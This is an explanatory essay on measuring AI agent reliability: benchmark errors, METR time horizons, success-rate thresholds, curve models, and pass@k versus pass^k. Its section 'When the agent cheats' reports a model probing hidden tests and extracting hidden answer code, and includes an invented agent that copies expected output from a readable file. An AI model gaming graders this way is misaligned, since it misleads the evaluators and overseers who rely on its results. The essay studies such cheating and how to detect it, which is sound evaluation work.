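Errors were even more common in FrontierMath, a set of 350 very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final figure was 42%, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338.

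In Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems. A model that solved every sound problem but never matched the incorrect answer listed for a faulty one would have scored only 62% on the old version. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected version, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that all the models' scores rose but their ranking stayed much the same. Faulty problems may therefore have little effect on a comparison between models and still make any claim about the hardest solvable problem wrong.

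Whether old answers can be rescored depends on where the fault is. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two faults that Epoch found in January 2026. One was in a grader, so Epoch rescored the old answers and found that several versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had been right. The other was in the wording of a problem, so the models had answered a different question and Epoch had to run the stronger ones again.

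The harder the problem, the fewer people can check the reference answer. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), which presents another set of mathematics problems, reports that the problems' authors corrected four answers while testing models. GPT-5.5 Pro had given three of the new answers. When a strong model disagrees with the reference answer on a very hard problem, the evaluator can't assume the model is wrong.

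Ansari and colleagues found the same in physics. Physicists examined 308 apparent errors by AI models on six benchmarks and attributed 194 to the question or its reference answer, 95 to the grader and only 19 to the model. After corrections, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.7%, up from 47.3%, on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions.

That rise came from removing questions rather than from accepting more answers. The number of questions fell from 202 to 116, while the score went from the equivalent of about 96 correct answers to about 91. The physicists had audited only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time in a separate set of runs. Faulty questions that it passed at least once stayed in, which probably makes the new score somewhat too high. The improvement on PHYBench is more convincing, because the score rose from 26.5% of 100 questions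 to 90.2% of 87, far more than removing 13 questions could explain.

### When the agent cheats

A capable agent may find and exploit a fault in the grader. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon in June, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In some attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

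According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR looks for such attempts with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review the suspicious ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the attempts it had caught.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
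| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not published |

METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure. This suits a firm that wants the work done, because an agent that copies the expected answer hasn't done the work. But the rule may underrate the model, since some of those attempts might have succeeded honestly if cheating had been impossible. This is a serious drawback for anyone trying to rule out a dangerous ability. The rule also relies on catching every case, because cheating that nobody notices still counts as success.

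Discarding the attempts treats them as no evidence either way. Harding and Sharadin's definition of capability supports this, since an attempt to fool the grader isn't an attempt at the task. But discarding them left METR with no results for several long tasks that would have been the most informative about the model's limits. That is why the interval is so wide (11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work). If a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, discarding those attempts also removes likely failures and makes the model look more capable than it is.

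Counting the attempts as successes means accepting the grader's score, which is defensible if the task's instructions didn't limit the method. Getting around a grader also takes skill, and people concerned with computer security will want to know that a model can do it. But the task was meant to test a different skill, and a model may need only minutes to find the answer to a problem that takes a person weeks. The result is also over 270 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks.

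METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

An evaluator who can't repeat the test should report the result under all three rules. If there is time, it is better to close the loophole, state plainly what the agent may not do, and rerun the affected tasks. METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat, so clearer rules might produce more honest attempts to measure.

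Suppose a reviewer reads the record of the invented agent's one success on the 40-hour task and finds that the agent copied the expected output from a file that the grader had left readable. The agent's result on that task is now 0 successes in 10 attempts if cheating counts as failure, 0 in 9 if the evaluator discards the attempt, and 1 in 10 if cheating counts as success. Under either of the first two rules, the longest task the agent has solved takes a person 16 hours, not 40. Its average success rate over all fifty attempts falls only from 58% to 56% or 57%, so a reader could not tell from the average that the 40-hour claim depended on a single copied answer.

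## Choosing the success rate

The evaluator also has to choose how often an agent must succeed for a task to count as solved. For the invented agent, raising the required rate from 50% to 80% shortens the hardest task it can solve from 4 hours to 1 hour. METR's headline figures use 50%. Anyone who needs a different rate can convert these figures with the formula behind METR's curve, but at very high rates the result depends more on the formula than on any test.

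### METR's curve

Kwa and colleagues model an agent's chance of success as

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task and ln is the natural logarithm. The researchers use each agent's results to fit h, the 50% time horizon, and β (beta), which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the input to σ is zero and σ(0) is 0.5, so the agent succeeds half the time.

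The same equation is simpler in terms of odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β

If β is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. A smaller β gives a flatter curve, which describes an agent that solves some very long tasks but also fails some short ones.

To find the horizon at another success rate X, we set p to X and take logarithms. The logarithm of the odds, ln(X/(1 − X)), is the logit of X, so logit(X) = β(ln h − ln t_X). Solving for the task length gives

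t_X = h · exp(−logit(X)/β)

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours. The logit of 80% is ln 4, or 1.386, and ln(10/2) is 1.609, so β is 1.386/1.609, or 0.86. The logit of 95% is 2.944, which gives a 95% horizon of 10 × exp(−2.944/0.86) hours, about 20 minutes. The same formula gives a 99% horizon of about 3 minutes. A developer using the 50% horizon could truthfully advertise this agent as able to do 10-hour tasks, even though a cautious customer who needs 99% reliability would be right to call it a 3-minute agent.

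### A constant chance of failure

In May 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model of the same data. He supposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person, as long as it hasn't failed already. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life:

p = (1/2)^(t/h)

An agent with a half-life of 10 hours succeeds on half of 10-hour tasks and a quarter of 20-hour tasks. The half-life model assumes that a long task consists of many subtasks, and that failing any one fails the whole task. The horizon at success rate X is h × ln X / ln 0.5, where h is the half-life. The 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon, because an agent that gets through each of three equal stretches 80% of the time gets through all three 51% of the time.

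Both models can start from the same 10-hour horizon:

| Required success rate | METR's curve (β = 0.86) | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 2 hours | 3.2 hours |
| 95% | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| 99% | 3 minutes | 9 minutes |

In Ord's model, every extra hour of task length multiplies the probability of success by the same factor, while on METR's curve every doubling of length multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. Ord's model therefore gives a higher chance of success on short tasks in this example and a lower chance on long ones. For a 40-hour task, the agent's chance of success is 6% in Ord's model and 23% on METR's curve.

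### What the results favour

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons. The two doubled at nearly the same pace, every 204 and 207 days, so the choice of success rate hardly affected the trend. If a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, then at that pace it takes about 16 months for models to reach 80% success on tasks where they now reach 50%.

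The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.5. On the original task suite, METR estimated its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes, a ratio of nearly 11. For Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model from early 2026, the 80% horizon was about 4 hours. METR gives only a lower bound of 16 hours for its 50% horizon, so the ratio is at least about 4.

In Ord's model, the ratio between the two horizons is always about 3.1, and all these gaps are larger. But METR reads the 80% horizon off its fitted curve instead of measuring it separately, so part of the gap may come from the shape of that curve. A fairer test compares both Ord's curve and METR's with the underlying successes and failures. When Ord did this by eye for the 2025 results, the two curves fitted about equally well, and he preferred his own because it was simpler.

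Gus Hamilton later fitted a Weibull curve, which engineers use to model the lifetimes of machine parts. It has one more parameter than Ord's curve and allows the failure rate to rise or fall during a task. Hamilton found that the rate fell for every model, and Ord accepted that his assumption of a constant rate was probably wrong.

Mixing easy and hard tasks can make the failure rate appear to fall as agents work, even if it is constant for every task and the agents get no more careful. Suppose half of all 1-hour tasks are easy, and the agent solves 90% of them, while the other half are hard, and it solves 40%. Its average is 65%. If the failure rate is constant for each kind, the agent solves 81% of easy 2-hour tasks and 16% of hard ones, or 48.5% on average. Someone who knew only the 65% and assumed a single constant rate would have predicted 0.65², or 42%, so the actual 48.5% would look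 like evidence of a falling failure rate.

Agents seem to get worse within a single attempt. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third of long attempts to 44% in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered from a mistake. This decline is compatible with Hamilton's result, because he compared tasks of different lengths rather than early and late steps of the same attempt. Nor is the decline direct evidence that the chance of a first mistake rises, since many of the later steps came after the agent had already made a mistake.

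The choice between METR's curve and Hamilton's Weibull curve is still open. METR's fits slightly better, but Hamilton's gives 99% horizons about a twentieth as long. For Claude Opus 4.5's results on the original suite, METR's formula implies a 99% horizon of 7 seconds, whereas a constant failure rate with the same 50% horizon implies 4 minutes. Both numbers depend on the assumed curve and were not measured, so a claim should not include either.

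### Why 99% is so hard to measure

A curve with two parameters can't closely fit the results at both ends of the range of task lengths, as Thomas Kwa pointed out in his January 2026 note for METR. He added that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model improves on very long tasks.

The invented agent shows how this happens. If its copied answer on the 40-hour task counts as a failure, the agent has 10, 9, 6, 3 and 0 successes in ten attempts at each of the five tasks. METR's curve then gives a 50% horizon of 5.8 hours and a 99% horizon of 13 minutes. If the success at 40 hours had been genuine, the 50% horizon would rise to 6.7 hours, but the 80% horizon would fall from 2 hours 11 minutes to 2 hours 6 minutes, and the 99% horizon would fall to 9 minutes. The results on the short tasks are the same in both cases, but the extra success on a long task flattens the whole curve, so it drops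 below 99% at a shorter task length.

Kwa recommends a more flexible curve to anyone with enough tasks to fit one. METR had too few tasks. It originally included the 80% figure mainly to check the trend.

Measuring a 99% horizon would take more tasks as well as a better curve. Kwa estimates that it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths. With only 30 tasks in a band, an agent that succeeds 99% of the time has a 74% chance of passing them all, and an agent that succeeds 95% of the time still has a 21% chance. The tasks have to be varied because a narrow set might leave out the rare kind that the agent fails. If each band ends at twice the length it starts at, covering 1 minute to 17 hours would take ten bands and about 3,000 tasks, while METR's enlarged suite has 228.

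Kwa says that a 99% horizon can also be measured only if well under 1% of the tasks are broken, unfair or wrongly marked. If 2% are impossible to pass, even a flawless agent scores 98%, and its 99% horizon comes out as zero. Reviewers found faults in SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath, so an error rate under 1% looks hard to achieve in a set of thousands of long tasks.

### A typical task or a random one

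"Succeeds 80% of the time on 1-hour tasks" can refer to a 1-hour task of average difficulty for its length or to a 1-hour task picked at random. Suppose an agent would succeed 80% of the time on the task of average difficulty, but 97% of the time on the easier half of real 1-hour tasks and 35% on the harder half. On a random task, its success rate is 66%. This is below 80% because the rate can rise by at most 20 points on easier tasks but can fall much further on harder ones. At 50%, the rate can rise as far as it can fall, so the two readings agree.

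*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss's reanalysis of METR's data, found that the 80% horizon is roughly ten times longer when it describes a typical task than when it describes a random one. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon was 21 minutes for a typical task and 0.8 minutes for a random one, while METR's figure was about 15 minutes. Moss at first took METR's figures to describe typical tasks and so called them too long.

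Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the random reading. METR fits its curve to all attempts at all tasks of a given length, so the hard tasks already lower the curve. Moss accepted that the original description was wrong but still doubted that METR's figure matches either reading exactly. For a model that Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's method gave about 110 minutes for a typical task and 5 minutes for a random one, while METR's figure was 42 minutes.

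A statistician who works with METR suggested that inaccurate estimates of human task times contribute to Moss's low figure for random tasks. Many of METR's human times are estimates, and the statistician recalled that where METR also had a measured time, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of 3 of it. A task estimated at 1 hour that really takes 5 will look unusually hard for its length. Moss's method treats such errors as real variation in difficulty, which lowers the result for a random task. The statistician's own model treated timed and untimed tasks separately, and its 80% horizons for recent leading AI models were about twice as long as METR's.

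The random reading is the useful one for a firm that will hand over whatever work comes in. But the correct figure is uncertain by a large factor, mostly because the human times are uncertain. On most METR tasks, repeated attempts either all succeed or all fail. An 80% success rate therefore describes something closer to an agent that can do only four tasks in five, which limits how much retries can help.

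### Reliability in different kinds of work

The success rate may fall quickly as tasks get longer in one kind of work and hardly at all in another. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested this with 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks into four bands by estimated human time, from under 5 minutes to over 2 hours, with 33 tasks from each field in each band. Ten open models made three attempts at each task with each of two scaffolds, and 23,392 attempts were completed.

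Many of the longest tasks were too hard for a pass-or-fail score to distinguish the models, so the researchers also gave partial credit. They divided each task into three to six subtasks, weighted by importance. On software tasks, the average score fell from 0.90 in the shortest band to 0.44 in the longest. On document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. These scores measure partial progress, not success rates, but they suggest that β differs greatly between the two fields. If success barely depends on length, β is close to zero and the formula for t_X gives meaningless horizons, either enormous or tiny.

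The models' ranking also changed with task length, and some that did well on medium tasks fell several places on the longest ones. A firm choosing between agents should therefore compare them on tasks as long as its own. The study's human times are estimates, which the researchers checked against their own times on a sample of tasks. The researchers tested no closed commercial models, so the exact scores may not carry over to the leading agents.

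### Success rates on real work

OpenAI's November report estimates success rates on real research tasks that its staff gave to agents. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate without human help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on those of four to eight hours.

Agents succeeded in 35% of attempts to launch training runs, a rate between those for monitoring the runs and writing code that serves models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

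We can put OpenAI's figures through METR's formula by treating the two bands as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their geometric midpoints.

| Month in 2026 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is close to the pace on METR's tasks. The 80% horizon grew by only about a third. These figures are rough, because each curve passes through just two points and the 80% horizons are far below two hours, the length of the shortest tasks in the data. Still, they show how two people could look at the same company's results and disagree about how fast its agents are improving.

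In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam bases his case against the METR chart on the 80% level. He estimates horizons of 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which are 33 and 41 times shorter than the benchmark trend. He also argues that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than that trend predicts. His 16-minute estimate agrees with the table partly by luck, since he had adjusted it upwards.

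The benchmark side of Naam's comparison is also an estimate, based on a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. His ratios imply benchmark horizons of about 9 hours for OpenAI's models and 6 hours for Google's. The longest 80% horizon he cites from METR's chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's figure on the other side of the comparison and 27 times Google's, so the gap is smaller without the extrapolation but still large.

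Part of what remains comes from the difference in speed between contractors and a company's own staff. The work also differs. Kwa and colleagues found that each additional "messy" feature lowered success by about 8 percentage points. METR's longer tasks had an average of 3.2 of the 16 features and never more than 8, whereas the researchers thought writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Lee points out that the goals of real work may also change along the way, and that people may disagree about whether the result is good.

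The tasks are also chosen differently. Kwa says that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two. He adds that AI companies train their models heavily on work that a program can grade, which may inflate benchmark scores. OpenAI's researchers give agents whatever work they think is worth delegating, and that changes as agents improve. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), relays OpenAI's warning that some of the change in its figures may come from this shift. The success rate could rise as researchers learn what agents are good at, or fall as they start trusting agents with harder work.

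OpenAI's grading is less strict than a hidden test. In its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcomes and left out the unclear ones, which makes the success rate too high if those were mostly failures. The September figures also counted tasks that a person had helped with. In over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, a person had intervened at least once. OpenAI changed its method for the November report, so the two sets of figures can't be read as one trend.

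Despite these flaws, OpenAI's figures are better for predicting how agents will do on research inside an AI company. METR's are better for comparing models, because every model gets the same tasks.

### Which success rate to require

The main argument for 50% is precision, because evaluators need fewer tasks to estimate the point where an agent succeeds half the time than the point where it succeeds at any high rate. The result also depends less on the shape of the curve, a few broken tasks distort it less, and it is the same whether the claim is about a typical task or a random one. A 50% threshold is the sensible choice for comparing models or following a trend. An 80% horizon is closer to what many users want and is still measurable, though with more doubt about the method.

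A firm deciding whether to hand over work should start with how much a failure would cost. Suppose a task takes an employee 4 hours, the invented agent succeeds at it 60% of the time, and checking the agent's result takes half an hour. If the check catches every failure and the employee then does the task from scratch, the average labour per task is 0.5 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.1 hours. The firm saves nearly half the labour, and it would break even at a success rate of 12.5%.

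Suppose the check misses one failure in ten, and a missed failure takes 200 hours to fix. Each failure then takes an average of 23.6 hours to deal with instead of 4, and using the agent takes an average of 9.9 hours, more than twice what the employee would have needed. The agent would have to succeed at least 85% of the time to be worth using. With no check, every failure takes 200 hours to fix and the required rate is 98%.

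Kwa similarly says that tasks where reliability is critical and the result is hard to verify need a success rate of 98% or more before they are worth automating. Making results easier to check can therefore help a firm as much as improving the agent. In METR's test on its own code, maintainers took only 3.5 minutes on average to score an agent's attempt, though they already knew the code well. Checking may also get harder as agents improve. Kwa expects an agent that needs half as many interventions to fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention will take more work.

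A firm that needs a 98% success rate can't tell from a published time horizon whether an agent will meet it. It can instead choose a narrow kind of task, such as one type of report or repair, and test the agent on several hundred real examples with a grader it trusts. This measures the agent's success rate on that kind of task, though it is little help in predicting how the agent will do on other work.

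## Setting the number of attempts

The success rates so far describe a single attempt. Someone who can rerun an agent until it succeeds can accept a lower rate than someone who needs it to succeed every time. The invented agent solved the 16-hour task in 3 of its 10 attempts. It will probably solve the task at least once in five more attempts, but it is very unlikely to succeed three times in a row.

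### One success or all of them

Two measures with confusingly similar names cover these cases. The first, pass@k ("pass at k"), is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The second, pass^k ("pass hat k"), is the probability that all k succeed. When k is 1, both equal the ordinary success rate. If an agent succeeds with probability p on every attempt at a task, and the attempts don't affect one another, then

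pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

An evaluator doesn't know p, only that c of n attempts succeeded. It is tempting to put c/n in place of p. But Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that this gives values of pass@k that are wrong on average. They used another estimator, and Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, gave the matching one for pass^k:

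pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k)/C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The first formula gives the share of all possible groups of k attempts, drawn from the n, that contain at least one success. The second gives the share in which every attempt succeeds.

For the 16-hour task, n is 10 and c is 3, so pass@1 is 30%. Of the 252 possible groups of five attempts, 21 contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92%. Of the 120 possible groups of three, one contains only successes, so pass^3 is 1/120, or 0.8%. Putting 0.3 into the simpler formulas would give 83% for pass@5 and 2.7% for pass^3. On average, that shortcut makes pass@k too low and pass^k too high.

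An estimator that is right on average can be far off in a single test. With one fewer success, the estimate of pass@5 would have been 78%. The evaluator also needs many more attempts than k, because when k equals the number of attempts, a single success gives a pass@k of 100%. Chen and colleagues made 200 attempts at each problem and estimated pass@k only for k up to 100.

The table shows the estimators' results for all five of the invented agent's tasks. The copied answer on the 40-hour task counts as a failure.

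| Human time for the task | Successes in ten attempts | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 hour | 9 | 90% | 100% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6 | 60% | 100% | 2% |
| 16 hours | 3 | 30% | 92% | 0% |
| 40 hours | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the required probability is 50%, the hardest task the agent can solve is the 4-hour task with one attempt, the 16-hour task if at least one of five attempts must succeed, and the 1-hour task if all five must succeed.

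### Why the average is not enough

An agent's average success rate doesn't show how much retries will help it. Suppose one agent has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt, while another always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. Both average 50%. If one success in five attempts is enough, the first agent solves 97% of the tasks and the second still solves 50%. If all five attempts must succeed, the first agent's rate falls to 3%, while the second's stays at 50%.

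A model's success rate can vary widely between tasks, as Yao and colleagues' τ-bench results show. In the benchmark's customer-service tasks, a language model plays the customer, so the wording of the conversation varies between attempts even though the request stays the same. GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, and its pass^8, the chance that all eight attempts at a task succeed, was about 25%. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must have solved some of the tasks nearly every time.

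For a shop, the 25% applies to eight customers who all make the same request. If the eight make different requests, chosen at random from the benchmark, the chance of serving them all correctly is 0.61^8, the lower figure of 2%. To estimate how often an agent will get through a varied day's work without a mistake, a firm should therefore multiply average success rates rather than use pass^k.

One model's results in *TEA-Bench-BR* (Estevam, 2026) show both patterns. In this benchmark, an agent receives written rules for autism screening in Brazil and must write a program that follows them. At level 1, the program scores one questionnaire. Level 2 adds a follow-up interview, and at level 3 the program must make referral decisions and export the records in a standard format. An attempt succeeds only if the program handles every hidden test case correctly. Google's Gemma 4 31B made three attempts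 at each of 36 tasks per level. The last two columns below show what would have happened if every task at a level had been equally hard.

| Level | Average success rate | Solved at least once | Solved all three times | At least once, if equally hard | All three times, if equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 89% | 69% | 99% | 47% |
| 2 | 85% | 100% | 64% | 100% | 62% |
| 3 | 79% | 100% | 47% | 99% | 49% |

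The averages at levels 1 and 3 are almost the same, but the failures were distributed differently. At level 3, they were spread across the tasks almost as evenly as if they had occurred at random. Many had a small cause, such as a missing check that a clinic's code contained only digits. The model's programs included this check in 98 of 108 attempts. At level 1, the model solved every task on two of the three questionnaires but succeeded in only a third of its attempts on the other, mostly because its programs accepted a type of answer that the rules exclude. A developer could truthfully say that the model solves every level-3 task, even though it solves fewer than half of them reliably.

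Evaluators should therefore publish n and c for each task. Readers can then work out pass@k or pass^k for any k up to n, which they can't do from an average.

A consistency score can supplement these numbers but not replace them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines outcome consistency as how consistently an agent succeeds or fails on repeated attempts at the same task. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which applies this work to 15 agents on two benchmarks, calculates it as (2p − 1)², where p is the observed success rate on the task. The score is 1 if all attempts succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. An earlier version of the formula had a statistical error that gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so 9 successes in 10 attempts scored the same as 5 in 10.

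On this scale, the invented agent scores 0.64 for the 1-hour task, 0.16 for the 16-hour task and the maximum of 1 for the 40-hour task, which it never solved. Real agents can also score well by failing consistently. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds 16.7% of the time, but its outcome consistency of 0.80 is the fifth highest of the 15 agents.

Researchers at Princeton found a large gap between pass@k and pass^k for every model. Newer models were clearly more accurate, but their overall reliability, which also covers things like safety and sensitivity to wording, improved much more slowly. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that often require web browsing, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest this is because larger models have more ways to approach a task,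 but it may also be partly because smaller models fail more tasks on every attempt.

### Why retries gain less than expected

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested how much retries help when a model must follow several instructions in one piece of writing, such as using exactly three paragraphs and avoiding a certain letter. Three models each got five attempts at each prompt. A program checked whether each attempt followed every instruction, and the prompt counted as solved if any attempt followed them all.

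| Model | Largest gain from five attempts | Gain that independence predicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 22 points | 53 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 points | 54 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24 points | 51 points |

The models achieved about two-fifths of the predicted gain. Nearly all the texts were different, but Vasileva concluded that a model tends to repeat a failure across attempts.

This doesn't have to mean that one attempt affects the next. Five independent attempts can raise the success rate by at most 53.5 percentage points over a single attempt, and only if the model's single-attempt success rate is about a third on every task. The predictions are so close to this maximum that they almost certainly use one average rate for prompts of unequal difficulty. The model nearly always fails some prompts and solves others on the first attempt, and retries add little in either case.

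Three example problems from Chen and colleagues show the size of the effect. Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, had a 90% chance of writing correct code to add 1 to every number in a list, a 17% chance for summing certain odd numbers and a 0.5% chance for unscrambling a text. The average is 36%. If every problem had that chance, five independent attempts would give an 89% success rate. With the actual chances, five independent attempts give 100%, 61% and 2%, an average of 54%, so the gain is 19 points instead of 53.

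The formulas for pass@k and pass^k still work for an agent with a known success rate on a particular task if conditions stay the same. They don't work if the same problem affects several attempts. For example, if a website the agent needs is down all afternoon, five attempts that afternoon will all fail. An evaluator can reduce this problem by spreading the attempts over several days.

Retries help more when the attempts differ more. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one small version of Codex was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. At the higher temperature, the average attempt is worse, but a hundred attempts cover more approaches. If a developer reports each measure at its best temperature, there may be no single configuration that achieves both results.

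Pass@k doesn't describe a procedure in which the second try builds on the first. Vasileva also asked models to check and revise their own output. The success rate didn't change for Claude Opus 4.7, but rose by 3.7 points for GPT-5.5 and by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro. If an agent can see its earlier failures, the evaluator should count the whole sequence as one attempt.

### Who picks the winner

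A high pass@k is useful only to someone who can recognise a success. If the invented agent makes five attempts at the 16-hour task, there is a 92% chance that at least one result is right. But a firm that can't tell which results are right and picks one at random still has a 30% chance of getting a correct one.

Chen and colleagues measured the difference on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. A version of Codex with extra training solved 37.7% of them with one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, it produced at least one program that passed the tests for 77.5% of them. The researchers then chose one program for each problem without using the tests, picking the one whose tokens had the highest average probability under the model. This raised the share solved from 37.7% to 44.5%, about a sixth of the possible gain.

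More attempts make it more likely that at least one is correct, but they may not make it much easier to pick out the correct one. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested models on several benchmarks with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On a sample of problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, a small Llama 3 model's pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of k attempts, rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. The researchers also chose a single answer per problem by majority vote or with a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers. Over the same range, the largest improvement from these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4% of problems solved. A majority vote can't select a correct answer that appears in 1% of attempts if a wrong answer appears in 20%.

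Extra attempts help much more when a program can check the result. Brown and colleagues ran a DeepSeek model on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of software repairs like those in SWE-bench Verified. It solved 15.9% of the tasks with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. The 56% figure assumes that someone can run the benchmark's own tests to choose among the attempts. In ordinary work, tests for a fault often don't exist until someone has fixed it.

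The tests that an agent can see may not help in choosing among its attempts. In Estevam's experiment, every attempt by Gemma 4 31B produced a program that passed the visible tests, but 19.4% of the programs failed a hidden case. Using the visible tests to choose a program would have been the same as choosing at random.

Even a fairly accurate checker can be inadequate when successes are rare. Suppose an agent solves a task in 1% of attempts, and the checker accepts every right solution and 1% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, the checker will accept 100 right solutions and 99 wrong ones, so an accepted solution is about as likely to be wrong as right. More attempts produce more accepted solutions but don't change this proportion.

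False passes also build up in benchmark scores when an agent gets hundreds of attempts. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite tasks had tests that could give different verdicts on the same program. Their results were similar without those tasks, so the unreliable tests don't explain the improvement from more attempts.

The choice between pass@1 and pass@k depends partly on how the answers will be checked. A firm with a reliable automatic check can use pass@k, with k set to the number of attempts it is willing to pay for. A firm without one should use pass@1, or measure how often its own method of selecting an answer yields a correct one.

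### Lucky guesses

With enough attempts, an agent can also get answers right by guessing. If it tosses a coin to answer yes-or-no questions, its pass@5 is 97%. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Models don't guess evenly over all possible answers, so they may do better than this when the correct answer is a common number such as 2 or 12.

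Some of Brown and colleagues' results look suspicious for this reason. A tiny model with 160 million parameters scored 0.27% on the MATH problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000. To check for lucky guesses, the researchers read 105 solutions with correct answers and found valid reasoning in over 90%. However, those solutions came from a different model, the small Llama 3, and were for easier, school-level word problems. The check supports the results for that model, but it doesn't show that the tiny model could solve the MATH problems.

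An evaluator can estimate how much guessing matters by calculating what a random guesser would score with the same number of attempts, k. If the model scores only slightly higher, someone has to read its reasoning as well as mark its answer. Guessing is much less of a problem when the task is to write a program that must pass many tests or a proof that a computer checks line by line.

### Whether training adds abilities

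The number of attempts allowed can change which of two models scores higher. Developers often improve a model with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at problems, a program usually checks the answers, and training makes the kinds of output that succeed more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

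*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them on all the benchmarks when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead with 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

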